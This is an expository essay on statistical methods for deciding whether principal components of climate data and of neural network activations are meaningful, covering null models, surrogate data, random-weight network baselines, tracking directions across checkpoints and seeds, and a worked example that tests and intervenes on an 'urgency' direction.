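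*Modified "Rule N" Procedure for Principal Component (EOF) Truncation* points out that Rule N is valid only for the first component, because each later test ignores the results of the earlier ones. Suppose the first eigenvalue in this example is 10. The other 19 directions then share the remaining variance of 10, or about 0.5 each. Noise that weak would rarely produce an eigenvalue much above 1, so a second eigenvalue of 1.5 would stand out clearly. Rule N would still reject it, because noise with the full variance of 20 can produce a second eigenvalue of about 1.9. The modified procedure corrects this by accounting for the larger eigenvalues at each stage.

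Pure noise is far too weak a null model for smooth data, because smoothness alone gives the leading components extra variance, as it did on the ring of weather stations. Passing Rule N shows only that the variables are correlated, which few people doubt for temperatures or activations.

### Noise as smooth as the data

Dommenget (2007), in *Evaluating EOF modes against a stochastic null hypothesis*, proposed a null model in which nearby places are alike but distant places have no special links. If Φ is the temperature at one place, measured from its average, then

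dΦ/dt = −aΦ + b∇²Φ + noise.

The first term pulls the temperature back to its average, the second spreads warmth to neighbouring places, and the noise represents weather that strikes each place independently. The ratio of b to a determines how far the similarity extends. The method has four steps:

1. Run PCA on the observed data.
2. Choose a and b so that the process is as smooth as the data, and calculate its covariance matrix C₀ for the same region.
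3. For each observed component u, calculate uᵀC₀u, the variance that the null model has along the same direction.
4. Rotate the leading components to find the direction whose share of the observed variance exceeds its share in the null model by the most.

Step 3 compares variances along the same direction, so it doesn't matter if the two sets of components come in a different order. Step 4 will find some excess even in data that the null model produced. Bayr and Dommenget (2013), in *Comparing the spatial structure of variability in two datasets against each other*, used simulations to estimate how much. If a direction has a share v of the variance, the data have S effective dimensions and there are N independent observations, the excess to expect by chance is about

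v√(2S/N), with a standard deviation of v√(2/N).

An excess two standard deviations above the expected one passes at about the 96% level.

In a test of the method on artificial data with a known answer, diffusion alone gave a left–right dipole 10% of the variance, and adding a separate force along the dipole raised this to 16%. Diffusion therefore accounted for most of the dipole's variance even when a real mechanism contributed to it. With 2,400 independent observations and about 13 effective dimensions, the rule requires an excess of 2.6 percentage points, so the extra 6 points pass easily. With 100 observations, chance alone would produce an excess of about 8 points, and the mechanism would be undetectable.

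Dommenget (2010), in *An objective analysis of the observed spatial structure*, applied the method to monthly sea temperatures from 1950 to 2008. The Indian Ocean Dipole had slightly less variance than the fitted diffusion process would give it, and Dommenget concluded that the dipole index does not represent a coherent link between the two sides of the Indian Ocean. In the tropical Pacific, the direction with the largest excess variance resembled El Niño, an undisputed mode.

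That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The dipole's variance no longer counts as evidence for a mode, but the evidence of a feedback between winds and sea temperatures remains. The analysis also pooled all months, although the dipole is seasonal. A mechanism that operates for part of the year could easily fail to stand out in the pooled data.

### Surrogates for activations

The diffusion model doesn't apply to activations because it spreads warmth between neighbouring points on a map, and the coordinates of an activation have no neighbours. Researchers can instead make surrogate data by scrambling real data to preserve some statistics and destroy others.

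Randomly reordering the tokens' activations, the most obvious null model, cannot test a principal component. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, point out that the covariance matrix is an average over tokens, so reordering them leaves every component unchanged.

Such a shuffle can still test claims about when a component is active. Degli Esposti and Montemurro replaced each word of 28 books and scientific texts with a fixed word vector and ran PCA on each text. For each component, they measured the gaps between the words that scored in the top 5%. If high-scoring words were placed at random, the standard deviation of the gaps would be about 0.975 times their average. The gaps were more uneven in the real texts than in shuffled ones for all 20 components of all 28 texts.

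They also used a subtler surrogate from their earlier paper, *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026). It keeps the exact count of every word and arranges the words so that common and rare ones cluster over long distances as much as in the original. The gaps in these texts were no more uneven than in the shuffled ones. The clustering along the components therefore depends on something beyond word frequencies and their long-range correlations, plausibly the recurrence of topics. But both surrogates only rearrange the same words, so comparisons with them can't show whether the components are real.

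Neuroscientists must also choose what to preserve. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* notes that ordinary shuffles preserve either the correlations between neurons or the smoothness of their activity over time, but not both. In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham offered a solution for data organized by time, neuron and experimental condition. As *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes it, the method draws surrogate datasets from the most random distribution that has the same averages and covariances across time as the data. Researchers can also require the same covariances across neurons, or across both neurons and conditions.

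The right surrogate depends on the claim being tested. A surrogate that keeps the covariances across neurons also keeps the principal components, so it can test whether the activity rotates in the plane of two components but not whether those components are special. Testing the components themselves requires a surrogate that keeps the smoothness of the activity and lets the covariances across neurons vary.

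A null model that preserves too little of the data's structure makes a test too easy to pass. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares ways of testing whether brain signals follow the loudness of speech. Shuffling the loudness values destroyed their smoothness, which made the correlations expected by chance look much too small. The same would happen if we shuffled tokens to test whether a component's score follows the mood of a story. If neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.9 in both score and mood, chance correlations are about three times as large as those from shuffled tokens.

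For the components of activations, a reasonable surrogate would keep token frequencies, smoothness and the lengths of the activations:

1. Draw one random vector for each distinct token, and reuse it wherever that token occurs.
2. Add a second random vector that drifts through each text, cₜ = r cₜ₋₁ + √(1 − r²) eₜ, where eₜ is fresh noise and r is the correlation between neighbouring activations after subtracting each token's average.
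3. Weight the two parts so that token identity explains the same share of the variance as in the real activations.
4. Stretch each result until it is as far from the average as the real activation it replaces.

This surrogate has no learned directions because its vectors are random. If topic and language persist to the end of each text, it would also need a constant vector for each text. Even so, a leading component that explains no more variance than the surrogate's leading component should not be interpreted. Exceeding the surrogate is less informative than failing to exceed it, because random vectors spread their variance over more directions than any real network's activations do.

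Comparison with an untrained network is a harder test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described what each direction responded to, and they scored each description by how well it predicted the direction's activity. In many settings, descriptions for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. The scores fell close to chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, which suggests that the readable directions mostly came from recurring tokens. Directions became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in the random copies.

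Classifiers show a similar effect. In *SAEBench* (2025), those that read the residual stream were right 94% of the time for a trained model and 84% for a random one. The trained model's score is therefore much less impressive than it seems when compared with guessing.

Heap and colleagues' best-matched copies had random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. One version kept the trained token embeddings, which makes it particularly useful for PCA because we can measure its variance along the original model's components, as in Dommenget's third step. With random embeddings, the two models' axes are unrelated, so we can compare only the eigenvalues. If a component explains no more variance in the original than in the copy with trained embeddings, it may have come straight from the embeddings, although later layers may still use it.

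Two other controls separate the effect of words from the effect of context. The first is to shuffle the input words and run the model again, which can change the activations because each depends on the tokens before it. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that shuffling barely changed which units responded to a language or how strongly, so those units probably respond more to which words are present than to grammar. The second, from *World Properties without World Models* (2026), is to subtract the part of the activations that fixed word vectors can predict and analyse the rest. That paper compares the result with removing a random subspace of the same variance, and with repeating the subtraction using word vectors assigned to the wrong items.

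### A fixed reference for checkpoints and seeds

A component that exceeds its null model in one version of a network may have a different rank or the opposite sign in the next version. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Observed and Simulated Extratropical Modes of Interannual Variability*, Lee, Sperber and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in climate models with common basis functions. They projected each model's data onto the EOF u from observations instead of calculating new EOFs for every model. The standard deviation of the scores u·x measures the strength of the pattern in that model, and regressing the model's data on the scores gives the model's own version of the pattern.

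Suppose one checkpoint of a network has variances of 10 and 9 along two directions, and the next has 9 and 10. Separate PCAs would show the first component turning by 90°. Projecting both checkpoints onto the original direction shows the actual change, a fall in its variance from 10 to 9.

Lee and colleagues found that the climate models resembled the observations more closely than separate EOFs had suggested, and that errors in strength could be larger than errors in pattern. But the method produces some of that resemblance itself. If C is the new covariance matrix, the regression pattern is

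p = Cu / (uᵀCu),

so u·p is always 1. If the new data were pure noise, with equal variance in every direction, p would equal u and the match would be perfect. A researcher should therefore also report the share of variance along u and compare it with a null model.

Shields and colleagues warn that common basis functions suit historical simulations but not climates in which the patterns change. Training may well change a network's patterns. Bayr and Dommenget's method can reveal such changes because it can compare a dataset with a second dataset instead of a null model. If the datasets come from two checkpoints, the method finds the direction whose share of the variance has grown most.

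Networks trained from different random seeds have unrelated axes, so the reference has to be the scores that a shared set of prompts receives in the first network. The researcher looks for a direction in the second network that reproduces those scores, then checks it on other prompts. This check is essential because, with fewer prompts than dimensions, some direction will almost always reproduce the scores perfectly.

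### The procedure

The steps below run from cheap to expensive. The last two need prompts that the earlier ones did not use.

| Step | What a failure means | What a pass permits one to write |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the data, averaging and scaling, then vary them slightly | The component depends on an arbitrary choice | "These activations vary strongly along this direction" |
| 2. Compare with a null model | Word frequencies, smoothness or architecture could explain it | "It has more variance than this null model gives it" |
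| 3. Check its separation from neighbouring components | The sample determines only a plane or larger subspace | "It is a distinct direction in these data" |
| 4. Repeat on subsets and other seeds | It belongs to one sample or one training run | "It recurs" |
| 5. Compare with another decomposition | The direction depends on PCA's criterion | "Two methods with different criteria find it" |
| 6. State a prediction and test it on new prompts | The name is wrong or too broad | "Its score tracks this variable" |
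| 7. Intervene, with controls | The model does not use it as predicted, or has a backup | "It carries this variable in this model, for prompts like these" |

After a failure at steps 3 to 5, the work can often continue with a claim about something else. The model may still use a direction that fails step 2, since Lampinen and colleagues' networks relied on features with little variance. Someone who already has a variable in mind can skip the components and start at step 6.

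Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 emails to a company, four from each of 500 customers, and records a small model's 1,000-dimensional activation at the last token of each email. The first three principal components explain 12%, 6% and 5.6% of the variance. The emails that score highest on the second component are urgent, so she provisionally calls it "urgency".

She starts by scaling every activation to length one, which barely changes the three components. Along these components, emails from the same customer have a correlation of 0.5, so the 2,000 emails count as about 1,140 independent ones. The activations have about 40 effective dimensions.

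The null model is a copy of the trained model that keeps the embeddings but has random weights in its layers. Bayr and Dommenget's rule determines how much more variance each component must explain than it would under the null model.

| Component | Share in the model | Share in the random copy | Excess, in points | Excess needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0% | 9.5% | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Second | 6.0% | 1.2% | 4.8 | 2.1 |
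| Third | 5.6% | 1.4% | 4.2 | 2.0 |

The first component fails because it separates emails that end with a name from those that end with a full stop, and the embedding of the last token is enough to explain that difference.

The second and third components pass, but they cannot be separated by North's rule. Their error bars overlap, running from 5.7% to 6.3% and from 5.4% to 5.8%, and sampling error would typically rotate each about 25° towards the other. She therefore writes about the plane they span instead of "the second component".

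She then splits the customers into two halves. The planes from the two halves are within 15° of each other, but the second components are 41° apart, so the axes within the plane do not recur. The plane also recurs in a network trained from another seed, where two directions reproduce the emails' scores in the plane with correlations of about 0.9 on held-out emails.

Independent component analysis of the scores in the plane finds the same two directions in both halves. One lies 35° from the second component, and urgent emails score high on it whether or not they are polite. Complaints score high on the other. The original component was a mixture of the two.

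Before going further, she writes down two predictions. The score on the new direction should follow people's ratings of urgency on 300 new emails, but not their ratings of complaint. And if she swaps that score from an urgent email into a leisurely one, the model's reply should promise action the same day without adding an apology. The new score correlates at 0.80 with urgency and 0.10 with complaint, compared with 0.71 and 0.54 for the second component. The swaps, on 200 new pairs of emails, give these results:

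| Direction swapped | Replies that now promise same-day action | Replies that now apologise |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency direction | 68% | 6% |
| Second component | 52% | 31% |
| Complaint direction | 9% | 61% |
| Control with the same variance | 4% | 5% |

Removing the urgency direction also lowers the share of urgent emails that get a same-day promise from 85% to 40%. She can now write that this direction carries urgency when this model answers customers' emails, and that the model partly relies on it. The remaining 40% suggests that some of the information also reaches the reply without passing through this direction. If she had steered with the second component and counted only same-day promises, she would have reported a success and missed the apologies.

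### Where the climate guide stops applying

Steps 1 to 5 would be familiar to a climatologist, but step 7 would not. Climatologists can experiment on a climate model, but they must then argue that the atmosphere works the same way. A researcher who swaps a score in a network is changing the system being studied. The researcher can also inspect the network's weights and use a copy with random weights as a null model, whereas climatologists can't make a copy of the atmosphere with random physics.

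Climatologists gain only a few winter months of data each year, while a network can process millions of new texts in a day. Sampling error in network studies therefore often depends on the compute budget, and climatologists' advice about small samples matters less. Their advice about choosing a region matters more, because researchers choose which texts the network processes, whereas climatologists take whatever weather occurs.

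Climatologists are better off in other ways. Their components are maps, so they can use the diffusion model and check whether a pattern moves when they change the region. They can also use physical laws: a pattern in pressure implies a pattern in the winds, and a proposed feedback has to supply enough heat in the right season. Shields and colleagues advise readers to ask of any component, "Does it make physical sense?" Interpretability researchers have no comparable laws for working out in advance which directions are possible, so they depend much more on the intervention. They also have to repeat it after further training, which can change a network's mechanisms.
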